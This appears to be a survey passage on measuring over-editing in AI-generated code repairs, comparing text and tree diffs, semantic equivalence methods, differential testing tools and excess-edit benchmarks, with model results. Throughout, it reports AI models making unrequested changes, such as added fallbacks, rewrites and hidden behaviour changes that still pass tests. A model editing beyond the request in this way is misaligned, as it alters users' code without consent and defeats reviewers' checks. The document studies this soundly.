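RefactoringMiner's scores may be somewhat inflated, because its developers also built the benchmark. They judged matches partly by the programmer's intent, which they had designed the tool to recover. But that would not easily explain why GumTree and MTDiff did very well on bug fixes but much worse on refactorings. Most bug fixes are small and leave the surrounding code where it was, so a tool has little to get wrong.

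A tree measure is therefore least reliable on the patches where people most want to use it. A small correction gets roughly the same score from any of these tools, but when an agent renames variables and splits up methods, the score may mostly reflect bad matching.

### Whether people find tree diffs easier to read

Studies with developers have mostly tested whether a tree diff is a good way to show someone a change. Reviewing this research, Lu and colleagues write that people often found GumTree's output easier to understand than an ordinary line diff. But in their own results, their line-based tool, BDiff, produced better diffs than Git, tree-based tools and language models. Much of the benefit of a tree diff may therefore come from recognising moves, which does not require a tree.

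Developers generally still use line diffs. Lu and colleagues explain that reviewers usually want to see the textual changes first, and that a tree differ needs a working parser for every language in the project. It also needs code that parses. Eshghie and colleagues ran their tree differ on 353,262 pairs of smart contracts and got a result for 96.1% of them. Most of the failures occurred because the researchers' automatic changes had introduced invalid syntax. An agent's unfinished patch could also fail to parse, and a measure would then have to use a text diff or give no score.

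These studies compare different descriptions of the same edit, while a measure of intrusiveness has to compare different edits. A diff that shows one moved block can be much easier to read than one that shows dozens of scattered lines, even though both describe the same patch. A diff can also be clear when it describes a rewrite that nobody wanted. A high readability score is therefore a reason to show reviewers a particular diff, but it is not evidence that the length of its edit script tracks how intrusive they find the patch.

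### Added cognitive complexity

The size of an edit also does not show whether it made the code harder to follow. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues use *cognitive complexity*, a score that G. Ann Campbell developed at the software company SonarSource. It can be calculated from the syntax tree of a single version. Each loop, condition or other break in the straight-line flow adds 1. Most also add 1 for every level of nesting around them, because a reader has to keep the outer conditions in mind.

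The original `total` function scores 3, with 1 for the loop and 2 for the `if` inside it. *Added cognitive complexity* is the score of the model's version minus the score of the reference version. It is 0 for the minimal fix, the hidden change and the rename, since none of them adds a loop or condition. For the rewrite, it is 0 if the tool counts the loop and condition inside a generator, and −3 if it doesn't.

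This score is useful for small edits that add structure, though it doesn't measure how much changed. For example, wrapping the loop in `if prices:` adds only three tokens but raises the score from 3 to 6. The new condition counts for 1, the loop now counts for 2, and the original `if` now counts for 3.

Zhu and colleagues' results show why it can help to have both numbers. With high reasoning effort, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 made edits of nearly the same size, exceeding the known fix by 0.145 and 0.151 in normalised token distance. But Kimi's repairs added many more branches or deeper nesting, raising cognitive complexity by an average of 0.77 points, compared with 0.05 for Qwen's.

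The score does not measure complexity outside the control flow. A patch can replace one clear line with convoluted arithmetic without raising the score. An unrequested rewrite can also make the score negative by simplifying the code, so a negative value is not evidence that the agent limited itself to the requested change.

### How closely tree and token distances agree

Zhu and colleagues also used a tool called DiffSitter to compare syntax trees for the 1,123 repairs that they scored by tokens and by lines. The tree measure's Spearman correlation with token distance was 0.910, almost the same as the line measure's.

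This may not show that the choice between text and trees hardly matters, because DiffSitter uses little of the tree's structure. *Module input_processing* on docs.rs, in the tool's documentation, describes a structure for going through a tree's leaves in sequence. The source code of *diffsitter 0.9.0* on docs.rs builds the items for comparison from those leaves. In the detailed trees that DiffSitter reads, the leaves are roughly the program's tokens. If a patch moved `return s` into the loop, DiffSitter would probably find no difference, because the leaves would be the same and in the same order.

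The two measures also give similar averages. Repairs from the four training methods exceeded the known fix by an average of −0.175, 0.725, 1.390 and 1.897 on the tree measure, and by −0.175, 0.645, 1.260 and 1.721 on a plain count of changed lines. So the 0.91 mainly shows that the results do not depend on details of how one counts tokens. It is much weaker evidence about a measure like GumTree's, which takes account of nesting and moves.

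Most measures also tend to agree on repairs like these. Short programs have few blocks to move and few places where a variable can appear. An edit that changes one token usually changes one leaf and one line, and a complete rewrite is large by any measure. In a repository, however, an agent can move a method of several hundred tokens to another file. A token count would record this as hundreds of deletions and insertions, while a good tree-diffing tool would record a single move.

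## Comparing what two versions do

Text and tree measures both rank the hidden change as the second smallest of the four patches to `total`, although it is the only one that miscounts refunds. To catch it, we have to compare what the programs do. A *behavioural difference* is an input on which two versions give different results. Every correct fix has some behavioural differences from the original function. The owner of `total` wanted a price equal to the limit to count, so a patch that never changed the result would have failed. We therefore look for differences that the request did not call for.

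The table shows the results for four small baskets, with a limit of 1000. It omits the rename and the rewrite, which return the same total as the minimal fix for any list of whole numbers.

| Prices | Original | Minimal fix | Hidden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500, 200 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| 500, 1000 | 500 | 1500 | 1500 |
| 500, −300 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| 500, 1000, −300 | 200 | 1200 | 1800 |

The owner asked for the new result in the second basket. The third basket has no price equal to the limit, so its total should stay at 200, but the hidden change returns 800. The last basket's total includes both a requested and an unrequested change. Comparing the hidden change with the original would show that this total had changed, but not how much of the change was requested. The difference between the hidden change and the minimal fix is the 600 cents that the owner didn't request.

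If the limit is positive, the hidden change differs from the minimal fix by twice the refund's value on every basket with a refund.

### Proving that two versions agree

A proof could cover every possible input, but no method can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. Suppose one function returns 0, and another runs a program Q and then returns 0. They agree exactly when Q finishes, and no procedure can decide that for every Q. *Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) notes that any analysis must therefore be unsound or incomplete. It will sometimes miss a difference, raise a false alarm or fail to reach an answer.

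Horwitz (1990), in *Identifying the Semantic and Textual Differences Between Two Versions of a Program*, accepted some false alarms so that her method would miss no change in behaviour. The method represents each version as a graph, with links showing which statements supply values to others and which conditions control them. It then sorts the statements of both versions into classes. Two statements can share a class only if they produce the same sequence of values whenever both programs finish. A statement in the new version counts as a *semantic* change if it has no partner in the same class from the old version. If it has a partner but their text differs, the change is only *textual*.

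In one of Horwitz's examples, a program sets a variable `x`, copies it to `y` and prints `y`. Changing a value assigned to `x` produces three semantic changes: one in the assignment and one each in the copying and printing statements, which now handle a different value although their text is the same. Renaming `x` produces only textual changes.

We can apply the same idea to `total` by hand, treating the minimal fix as the old version. The rename has three textual changes, one for each statement that mentions `s`, and no semantic ones. The hidden change has two semantic changes, one in the addition and one in the `return` statement. The rewrite would probably raise a false alarm, because the method groups statements partly by their operators and the minimal fix has no call to `sum`.

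Horwitz's algorithm could not have handled `total`, because it worked only for a small language without arrays or procedure calls. She also proposed measuring the size of a change by adding the number of changed statements to the number of new links between statements. But finding the pairing of old and new statements that minimises this sum is NP-hard, just as finding the shortest edit script with moves is hard.

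*Semantic Diff* (Jackson and Ladd, 1994) describes a tool that works out which results of a procedure depend on which inputs, without pairing statements between versions. It then reports the dependences that appear in only one of the two versions. Renaming a local variable has no effect, but two versions can have the same dependences and still compute different values. In every version of `total`, the result depends on the prices and the limit, so the comparison would miss the hidden change. Apiwattanapong, Orso and Harrold point out that the tool also examines only one procedure at a time.

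Benny Godlin and Ofer Strichman developed a stricter check called *regression verification*, which tries to prove that two similar C programs give the same output for the same input whenever both finish. The method turns loops into recursive functions, pairs up the functions of the two versions, and starts with those that call no others. When comparing a pair, it assumes that matching calls inside them return equal results, much as a proof by induction does.

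For the minimal fix and the rename, such a proof would need to examine only one step of the loop, showing that if the two running sums are equal before a price is processed, they are equal after it. For the hidden change, the proof would fail at this step, and any negative price would be a counterexample. The method gives no guarantee about inputs on which one version never finishes. It can also fail to prove that two programs are equivalent when they are, for example when one does in a single loop what the other does in two.

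*SymDiff* (Lahiri, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2012) checks whether procedures are equivalent and displays differences in their behaviour. It works on programs written in Boogie, an intermediate language designed for verification. Translators to Boogie exist for C, C# and x86 machine code, but Microsoft's project page offers front ends for only C and Boogie.

A bug fix should change how a program behaves, so full equivalence between the old and new versions is the wrong goal. In *Mutual Summaries*, Hawblitzel, Kawaguchi and colleagues described a more general kind of contract between two programs and built a prototype in SymDiff. Such a contract can express, for example, *conditional equivalence*, which requires two versions to agree on every input that meets a stated condition.

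For `total`, the condition could be that no price in the basket equals the limit. The minimal fix agrees with the original on every basket that meets this condition, but the hidden change does not. The result is close to what the code's owner wants to know, and getting it doesn't require a reference patch. But somebody has to write the condition, and the proof doesn't cover baskets that contain a price equal to the limit.

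Person, Dwyer and colleagues (2008), in *Differential symbolic execution*, offered a way to work out the condition automatically. *Symbolic execution* runs a program on symbols instead of actual numbers. Whenever a condition could be either true or false, it follows both possibilities and records what each one assumes about the input. Comparing the records for two versions shows which inputs they treat differently and what the effects are. For a basket with a single price p and a positive limit, the comparison would look like this:

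| Condition on the price | Minimal fix returns | Hidden change returns |
|---|---|---|
| p is above the limit | 0 | 0 |
| p is from 0 up to the limit | p | p |
| p is negative | p | −p |

The last row completely describes the difference for one-price baskets. Longer baskets have more cases because the minimal fix either counts or skips each price. Each additional price doubles the number of cases, so a basket of 20 prices has more than a million. The function also accepts lists of any length, so no finite list of cases can cover every basket.

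A tool that only checks inputs up to a certain size can still do more than ordinary testing. *Practical, low-effort equivalence verification of real code* (2011) describes a tool that compares C functions along a finite number of paths, and reports that it often covered every feasible path for a given input size. For `total`, such a result might show whether the two versions agree on baskets of up to five prices, but it would not prove that they agree on baskets of six.

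All of these methods need a precise model of the programming language and of any library code that affects the result. Such a model is difficult to provide for a large Python project, and much of the research on AI-written patches takes the simpler approach of running the code.

### Running both versions

*Differential testing* runs two versions on the same inputs and compares the results. Nobody has to work out the correct answers in advance, but the inputs reveal a difference only if they reach the changed code and make it behave differently. General-purpose tests may do neither, so recent tools use language models to write tests aimed at a particular change.

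PatchDiff, the tool from *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, compares an agent's patch with the developer's. It runs the project's existing tests and records the chains of function calls that lead to changed code. It then selects up to ten functions that the tests call directly, preferring those closest to the change. For each function, it gives a language model both patches, the surrounding code and example call chains, and prompts it to write tests that pass on one version and fail on the other.

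The model gets two rounds to repair tests that don't work. PatchDiff then runs each remaining test 20 times on both versions to exclude tests that pass or fail at random. A test counts only if it passes every time on one version and fails at least once on the other.

Aiming tests at the change made a large difference. PatchDiff exposed a behavioural difference in 56 of 133 patches, while the general test generators Pynguin and CoverUp exposed none. The comparison somewhat favours PatchDiff, because Pynguin produced tests for only 3 of the patches and CoverUp for only 40. But about 83% of the patches that PatchDiff flagged had also passed all of the developers' tests in the project, including those that the benchmark normally leaves out.

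The researchers also traced the cause of the difference in each of the 77 flagged patches they examined by hand. In 36, the agent and the developer had made the same change in different ways, and in 16 their changes did not correspond at all. In 21, the agent had changed behaviour that the developer had left alone. The reverse happened in only 4.

Those 21 patches come closest to over-editing. They make up 27% of the sample, and PatchDiff had flagged about 30% of all passing patches, so perhaps 8% of passing patches changed behaviour through an addition of this kind. Some additions may have been useful, such as code to handle an unusual input. But 8 of the 22 patches that the researchers judged incorrect were wrong because of additions. One of these fixed a bug in Django, a framework for building websites, but also repeated a line that adds an item to a list, so the list contained duplicates.

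Two of the four flagged patches that the researchers judged correct differed from the developer's reference patch only because the developer had made an extra, irrelevant change.

*DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that compares code before and after a *pull request* (a proposed change to a project), without a reference patch. The tool reports a difference if the two versions produce different outputs, if only one raises an error, or if they raise different types of error. It ignores incidental output such as timestamps.

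Changed code is often inside a private function that other programs are not supposed to call. DiffTestGen follows the calls backwards until it finds public functions that lead there, and it gives the language model instructions for importing and using them. After a round of tests, it calculates how much of the change each test ran:

```
union coverage = (changed old lines run + changed new lines run)
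                 / (all changed old lines + all changed new lines)
```

The old lines matter because a patch can remove behaviour, and a deleted line can run only in the old version. If the tests miss some changed lines, the tool shows the model those lines and an earlier test that came close to reaching them, then prompts it to write more tests.

Tests with full coverage can still miss a difference. With a limit of 1000, a basket containing only a price of 500 runs both lines that the hidden change altered, in the old version and the new one. Its union coverage is 100%, but both versions return 500.

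DiffTestGen exposed differences in 78.2% of 463 pull requests from four Python projects, with an average union coverage of 90.7%. In a comparison on 439 of these pull requests, it found differences in 350, while an earlier tool called Testora found them in 251. Even when Hu and colleagues let Testora generate about 67,000 tests instead of 14,000, it found differences in only 277. DiffTestGen needed about 15,000 tests, averaging four cents and 16 minutes per pull request.

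These percentages do not measure over-editing, because people usually open a pull request to change something. To look for unintended changes, Hu and colleagues used a language model to compare the differences with the pull request's description in the 70 pull requests where only DiffTestGen had found a difference. The model flagged 7 as possible faults, and the researchers confirmed 5 by hand.

The same method could compare an agent's patch with the user's request. It would work best when the request is detailed, because a vague one can leave it unclear what the program should do on an unusual input, as often happened in the PatchDiff study. Even with a vague request, the generated tests would show the user what had changed, and they could also help to grade the separate parts of a patch.

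### Edits that should not change behaviour

Behavioural differences are easier to interpret when the request is only for a refactoring, because the original program can then serve as the reference and every difference is unrequested.

In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) asked six language models to make Python programs faster or simpler, and to return a program unchanged if they could not edit it safely. The researchers checked the results by *differential fuzzing*, which runs both versions on many automatically generated inputs. They used 1,000 inputs for a whole program and 2,000 for a function, and classified a refactoring as not equivalent if they found a single mismatch.

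About 26% of the 3,538 refactorings analysed changed the program's behaviour. The rate ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral, and requests for simpler code caused about as many behaviour changes as requests for faster code. None of the six models is among today's strongest, so these rates are a poor guide to how often current agents change behaviour.

The results for the benchmarks' own tests depend less on which models were used. About 22% of the refactorings that changed behaviour still passed all of those tests. More tests did not seem to help. One benchmark averaged 21 tests per problem and another averaged 3, but the tests in both missed about 22% of the faulty refactorings. Extra tests add little if they follow the same paths through the program.

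In real projects, a patch may rename a method, and a test that uses the old name then won't run on the new version, even if the behaviour is the same. *SemaDiff* (Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by testing unchanged code that calls the changed code. When there was too little calling code, the tool had a language model write a new class that used only public methods and worked with both versions. The tool then generated tests for the calling code and compared the results from the two versions.

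In one example from an Apache project, a developer replaced three lines that copied an array into a new list with the single expression `Arrays.asList(tokens)`. The method still returned the same items in the same order, but the old list was an independent copy, and the new one is a fixed-size view of the original array. Adding an item to the new list causes an error, and changing an item also changes the array. A reviewer could easily mistake this for a harmless simplification.

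Ayub and colleagues tested SemaDiff on 183 Java commits they had labelled by hand, and it classified 76% of them correctly. Every behavioural change it reported was real, but it found only 59% of the commits that changed behaviour. Nearly all of its successes depended on the newly written classes, since tests of the existing calling code revealed only about 15% of the changes it found.

The labels also depend on how a change in behaviour is defined. Ayub and colleagues counted any added functionality, including making a private method public. Making a method public doesn't affect how existing programs run, but it lets other programmers call the method and come to depend on it. A stricter definition that counted only effects on existing uses would have changed some of the labels.

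### When the tests find no difference

When a tool reports a difference, it gives an input that anyone can use to check it. A report of no difference is much weaker evidence, because the tool may not have tried an input that would reveal one. In the SemaDiff study, only about 69% of the commits for which the tool found no change had preserved the program's behaviour. This share would be higher in a collection where behaviour changes were rare, but about half of the commits in the study changed behaviour.

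GPT-5 was more accurate, and it read the commits without running anything. It classified 87% of them correctly and found 92% of the behavioural changes, although about 16% of the changes it flagged were false positives. A language model may flag a suspicious edit that the generated tests miss, while running a test can confirm that the behaviour changed.

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *DIFUZZI*, tested whether language models could also find inputs that show how two programs differ. They asked three models to compare pairs of programs and suggest such inputs, then ran them. When the two programs had been written separately, 86% of the inputs from Kimi K2.5 exposed a difference, compared with 72% from Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 11% from Qwen 2.5 Coder. So it is worth asking a model for a counterexample, but also running it before treating it as evidence against the patch.

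If the inputs are independent random draws, we can calculate how much a clean result rules out. Suppose that a share q of all inputs would expose a difference. The chance that n inputs all miss it is:

```
chance of missing the difference = (1 - q)^n
```

If 5% of baskets contain a refund, a test of 20 random baskets will miss the hidden change about 36% of the time, and a test of 100 will miss it about 0.6% of the time. If 1,000 random baskets show no difference, probably no more than about 0.3% of all baskets would. This estimate applies only to baskets drawn in the same way. A thousand baskets from a shop that never gives refunds would not show how the hidden change affects refunds.

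### Turning differences into a number

DIFUZZI, the tool that Dristi and Dwyer built, produces a score instead of a yes or no:

```
similarity = inputs with the same outcome / all inputs tried
```

Two versions have the same outcome if they give identical outputs or if both fail. Subtracting the similarity from 1 gives the share of inputs that differ. If we compare the patches with the minimal fix, the rename and the rewrite always score 0. The score of the hidden change depends on how many baskets contain a refund:

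| Baskets with a refund | Share that differ for the hidden change | Share that differ for the rename or rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 5% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% |

The patch is the same in every row, so the score depends on the baskets as well as the patch. Small decisions about how to generate the baskets can change the score a lot. If each price, rather than each basket, has a 5% chance of being a refund, about 40% of ten-price baskets will contain at least one refund. If a program draws every price evenly from the whole numbers between −1000 and 1000, 99.9% of them will.

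Even the rewrite's score of 0 depends on the inputs. If the shop recorded prices in dollars instead of cents, ten prices of 0.1 would add up to 0.9999999999999999 in the loop. The rewrite would return 1.0 in recent versions of Python, where `sum` corrects for such rounding errors. This is a behavioural difference that nobody requested, although the shop's owner might consider it an improvement.

In DIFUZZI, a language model uses the reference program and at least one example to write a program that generates inputs. A fuzzer then varies those inputs to reach different parts of the code. For a binary search, the generator made sorted lists and searched them for numbers that were only sometimes present. For `total`, the result would depend on whether the generator allowed negative prices. The function contains no reference to refunds, so a model given an example with only positive prices might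 leave out negative ones.

Dristi and Dwyer compared DIFUZZI's scores for 500 pairs of programs with scores from the benchmarks' own tests. The Spearman correlation was 0.94, against 0.86 for the best language model that estimated similarity by reading the code. This is good evidence that DIFUZZI can rank programs without ready-made tests, but not that its scores match how often users would encounter a difference, because neither set of inputs came from actual use.

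How a method treats errors also affects the score. DIFUZZI counts two failures as the same outcome, while DiffTestGen distinguishes types of error. DIFUZZI also checks that its generator produces inputs the reference program can handle, and only 8 of about 459,000 inputs made a reference program fail.

That is reasonable for testing whether two programs solve the same problem, but it could miss the unrequested checks and fallbacks that Zhu and colleagues often found in over-edited repairs. Suppose an agent makes `total` return 0 when the list of prices is missing, where the original raises an error. The shop might then record a day without sales instead of noticing that its data had failed to load. A generator that produces only valid baskets would not reveal this change.

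Counting the differences separately would make the result depend less on how often each one occurs, but many inputs can expose the same difference, as every basket with a refund does with the hidden change. Hu and colleagues' main result is therefore the number of pull requests with a difference, not the number of tests that expose one. The technique in *Automating Differential Testing with Overapproximate Symbolic Execution* groups and ranks differences because a raw log contains many duplicates and mixes intended changes with unintended ones.

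The share of inputs on which two versions disagree also doesn't measure how serious the differences are. An error of one cent counts as much as an error of a thousand dollars. For `total`, we could add up the amounts by which the versions disagree, but most programs have no natural unit for measuring differences. A shop could learn more by running both versions on a month of real baskets and, separately, on a set of unusual ones. The real baskets would give an estimate of how often customers would be affected, and the unusual ones might reveal faults that didn't show up in that month's sales.

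### Effects outside the output

Tools can compare only what they record, which is usually return values, printed output and errors. Consider another version of the rewrite:

```python
def total(prices, limit):
    prices.sort()
    return sum(p for p in prices if p <= limit)
```

It returns the same total as the minimal fix for every list of whole numbers. But `prices.sort()` rearranges the caller's own list, so a receipt printed afterwards would show the items in a different order. A tool would detect this *side effect* only if it compared the lists after the call as well as the totals.

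DIFUZZI does not yet record changes to files or to data shared between parts of a program, so it would have missed the file format change in GPT-5.5's repair of the processor-usage function.

A test can also miss a difference because of how it calls the two versions. If a patch renames the parameter `limit` to `maximum`, existing code that calls `total(prices, limit=1000)` will fail, but a test that supplies the values by position, as in `total(prices, 1000)`, will still pass.

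The sorted version is also slower on most long lists. Speed is harder to compare than output because it varies from one run to the next. A tool has to time each version repeatedly, and somebody has to decide how large a slowdown matters. The test data also has to be large enough to reveal a slowdown, since sorting a basket of three prices takes almost no time.

Recording more of a run generally reveals more differences. *SchedCheck* (Si and Zhang, 2026) ran students' projects in Scratch, a visual programming language for beginners, and changed the order in which scripts started. Among projects with scripts that ran at the same time, at least 21% ended in a different state. The figure rose to 25% when the comparison also included more detailed records of the run.

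But a very detailed record would include things a code owner may not care about. If a tool recorded every value of every variable, the rewrite would differ from the minimal fix on almost any basket, because the rewrite has no variable called `s`. The tool would then be measuring how the program is written, as text and tree measures do.

Comparing the outputs of two versions doesn't measure how easy the code is to read. If an agent replaced every local variable name in a project with random letters, the patch would probably still get a perfect score.

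## Subtracting the change the task required

Text and tree distances increase with the size of an edit, whether or not the request called for that much change. To measure over-editing, we need to estimate how much change the task required and separate it from the rest.

### Excess over a known fix

The simplest method is to subtract. The *excess edit distance* of a patch is its distance from the original code minus the reference patch's distance from the same code:

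```
excess = d(model's version, original) - d(reference version, original)
```

Zhu and colleagues use this formula with normalised token distance. If the minimal fix to `total` is the reference, the excess is 0 for that fix, 0.12 for the hidden change, 0.20 for the rename and 0.65 for the rewrite. We subtract the same 0.05 from every score, so the order of the patches stays the same. Subtraction matters more when we average over tasks that need different amounts of change.

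The formula compares the sizes of two patches, not their contents. Suppose a developer fixed a bug by changing ten tokens. An agent might fix it by changing only six, then rename a variable in four places. The agent's excess would be about 0, although nobody asked for the rename.

To get a reference they could trust, Zhu and colleagues inserted the bugs themselves. They took 400 Python functions from BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks with solutions and tests. A program inserted one bug in 232 of the functions and two in the other 168, choosing from a fixed list that included shifting a list index by one and swapping `max` for `min`. The researchers kept a buggy function only if it failed its tests. The functions average about ten lines, and undoing the bugs never changes more than two lines.

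These fixes have an average normalised distance of only 0.017, so subtracting them hardly changes the scores. The benchmark works mainly because its tasks require such small edits that almost everything else a model changes is extra.

Each model received a description of the function, the faulty code and a request to "fix and complete" it. In a second run, the request also included an instruction to "keep as much of the original code as possible". The table shows the results for six models with reasoning turned on, and the average for all 50 configurations. The pass rate, or *Pass@1*, is the share of tasks on which a single attempt passed every test. The excess is an average over the repairs that passed.

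| Model | Excess, plain request | Excess, told to keep code | Pass rate, plain request | Pass rate, told to keep code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.075 | 0.059 | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.097 | 0.048 | 86.3% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.145 | 0.077 | 85.8% | 87.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.265 | 0.218 | 76.3% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.299 | 0.159 | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.395 | 0.226 | 72.3% | 81.0% |
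| Average of 50 configurations | 0.195 | 0.131 | 81.5% | 83.7% |

An excess of 0.195 is about 20 unneeded token changes in a 100-token function. The extra instruction reduced the excess in all 50 configurations and raised the pass rate in 40, by an average of 2.3 percentage points. Many models can evidently make smaller repairs without losing correctness, but don't by default. The plain request may have contributed to the excess, since a model could take "complete" to mean that it should add code.

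A stricter instruction can reduce the excess further. For Qwen3-14B, the instruction in the table lowered the excess from 0.123 to 0.074, and a limit of three edited lines lowered it to 0.024. The pass rate was almost the same with the three-line limit (79.3%) as with the plain request (79.0%).

Newer models did not always edit less. GPT-5.5 had a smaller excess than GPT-5, but Claude Opus 4.7 had a slightly larger one than Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no longer their developers' newest models, so the table is more useful for showing that models differ widely than for identifying which current model edits least.

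Task difficulty alone did not explain over-editing. Errors in slice bounds, which determine what part of a list to take, had the largest average excess, 0.353, but also the highest pass rate, 87%, among the kinds of fault that led to the most over-editing. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a small error of this kind can look like a sign of wider problems, such as missing checks, so the model treats the surrounding code as possibly faulty too.

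### What the extra edits were

Zhu and colleagues sorted 530 repairs by type, all with an excess of at least 0.5. GPT-5.5 proposed the categories, and the researchers settled the definitions, then used the same model to label the repairs. Besides the four types already described, about 3% of the repairs added a fallback resource. In one, GPT-5.5 fixed a word counter but also added a built-in list of common words for it to ignore.

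GPT-5.5 later labelled all 8,195 passing repairs in the same collection. The table shows how often it assigned each of the main labels. A repair could have several labels.

| Excess | Added checks or fallbacks | Solved the task again | Changed outputs or side effects | Added polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 0.1% | 0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Up to 0.1 | 13.8% | 2.4% | 17.9% | 4.5% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 34.4% | 11.4% | 29.3% | 19.3% |
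| 0.3 to 0.5 | 49.1% | 37.1% | 32.9% | 24.5% |
| 0.5 or more | 67.5% | 66.8% | 36.4% | 23.2% |

As expected, repairs that solved the task again were rare at a low excess and common at a high one. Changed outputs and side effects, however, were already the most common type among repairs with an excess of 0.1 or less, and were only about twice as common among the largest repairs. Labels from different AI models agreed least for this type, but the pattern fits the hidden change to `total`, whose excess is only 0.12. A low average excess is therefore weak evidence that a model leaves behaviour unchanged.

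A high excess could also come from a valid fix that differs from the reference. To find out how often this happened, one person examined 100 passing repairs with a high excess. They judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits and 17 were valid alternative fixes, and could not decide about the other 4. So a high excess usually indicates over-editing.

### Counting the necessary lines

Excess distance doesn't show which parts of a patch were necessary. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* uses planted bugs to estimate this, with two scores:

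```
precision = necessary changed lines / all changed lines
recall    = bugs fixed / bugs planted
```

Suppose a program has three planted bugs. To check a model's repair of one of them, the evaluation starts with the buggy code and applies the known fixes for the other two. It then adds only the block of lines that the model changed around the remaining bug. If the tests pass, that bug counts as fixed.

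The evaluation program then looks for the shortest run of lines within the block that still passes the tests. Those lines count as necessary, up to the length of the known fix plus a tolerance. For single-line bugs the tolerance is two lines, so a model that needs three lines instead of one doesn't lose precision.

The minimal fix to `total` has a precision and recall of 1. The hidden change alters two neighbouring lines, but the corrected comparison would pass the test without the call to `abs`, so the change has a precision of 0.5. The rewrite changes five lines, counting deletions. Replacing only the `return` statement with the new line, and keeping the old loop, would also pass the test, so the rewrite has a precision of 0.2.

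The rename scores worst. It changes `s = 0`, leaves the next line unchanged and changes the three lines after that, which makes two separate blocks. The block with the corrected comparison fails when tested alone because `subtotal` has no starting value. Precision and recall are therefore both 0, although the whole patch passes the test and behaves exactly like the minimal fix.

The researchers found similar errors when they inspected passing patches with imperfect scores. In 16.5% of these patches, the recall score missed at least one bug fix. About 70% of those were correct programs whose fixes went unrecognised because of over-editing or restructuring.

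To build the benchmark, the researchers used language models to plant bugs and kept only those that made a program fail its tests. The main set has 5,751 programs, each with one to four single-line bugs. The researchers told all nine models in the main comparison to edit as little as possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest precision, 72% and 71%. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning passed the tests most often, on 79% of the programs, but its precision was only 45%. GPT-5.1-Codex passed on 76% with a precision of 40%.

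The researchers had removed 1,838 easy programs, on which at least seven of the nine models had perfect scores, and removing them makes these figures look worse. With the easy programs included, GPT-5.1-Codex's precision was 50%, but still the lowest of the nine.

A second set has 484 programs with longer bugs, including some in files from real repositories:

| Model | Passed all tests | Precision | Recall |
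|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.1% | 77.8% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.3% | 60.9% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.8% | 77.8% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 68.6% | 37.1% | 59.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43.4% | 45.7% | 62.3% |

GPT-5.5 passed the tests more often than Opus 4.7, but a much smaller share of the lines it changed were necessary. Zhu and colleagues used different bugs and a different measure, and also found that GPT-5.5 made much larger edits than Opus 4.7. The difference between the two models is therefore unlikely to come from how either benchmark was built.

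Precision also depended on the instructions. On a sample of programs with single-line bugs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision was 40 percentage points lower when the prompt let it debug freely, and GPT-5.1-Codex's was below 20% under the same prompt. Allowing models several attempts and showing them the test results helped them fix more bugs but generally did not improve precision. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a precision of about 50% even though it could see the tests and error messages.

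### Setting a limit on extra change

An average excess doesn't show how many repairs were acceptably small. The *fix_p* score in *QiMeng-PRepair*, which accepts passing repairs up to p times the size of the reference, counts them directly. To estimate the chance of getting at least one acceptable repair in k attempts, the researchers sample n repairs, count the c acceptable ones and calculate:

```
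fix_p@k = 1 - C(n - c, k) / C(n, k)
```

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen repairs are unacceptable. If 5 of 20 repairs are acceptable, fix_p@1 is 25% and fix_p@5 is about 81%.

Two older models were tested on 164 Python functions with planted bugs. Gemini 2.0 Flash passed the tests on 90.7% of single attempts and GPT-4 on 84.5%. With p set to 1, which allows no more changed lines than the reference has, GPT-4 scored higher, with 52.2% to Gemini's 44.9%.

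Raising p to 1.5 increased GPT-4's score only slightly, to 53.3%, but raising p to 2 increased it to 60.7%. This is probably because a repair changes a whole number of lines, so if the reference changes one line, a limit of 1.5 still allows only one.

Asking for minimal changes usually raised the fix_p scores of these two models, but it could also reduce the share of attempts that passed the tests. On bugs in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, the instruction raised GPT-4's fix_p score at p = 1 from 2.3% to 22.1% but lowered its pass rate from 69.5% to 56.0%.

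The next table compares the three approaches on the patches to `total`. The last column gives the smallest p that would accept each patch.

| Patch | Excess distance | Precision | Recall | Smallest p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal fix | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden change | 0.12 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Rename | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Rewrite | 0.65 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |

With p set to 2, the score accepts the patch that miscounts refunds and rejects two that don't. A limit also doesn't measure how far a patch exceeds it, so changing three lines where the reference changes one gets the same score as changing sixty.

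### Using the developer's patch

For bugs that nobody planted, the usual reference is a developer's patch. *Can It Edit?* (Cassano, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes an early attempt to measure unneeded code in correct edits, using a benchmark of 105 Python editing problems that programmers wrote by hand. Its *ExcessCode* measure estimates how much unused code a model typically produces when its edit is correct. But unneeded code can still run, as the call to `abs` in the hidden change does for every price that the function counts.

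In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) compared patches from 28 repair systems with developers' patches on SWE-bench Verified. For each task that a system solved, they divided the number of lines its patch added and deleted by the number for the developer's patch, then averaged these ratios for each system. All 28 averages were above 1, and their median was 2.2, close to the 2.33 that Goel and colleagues found on the same benchmark.

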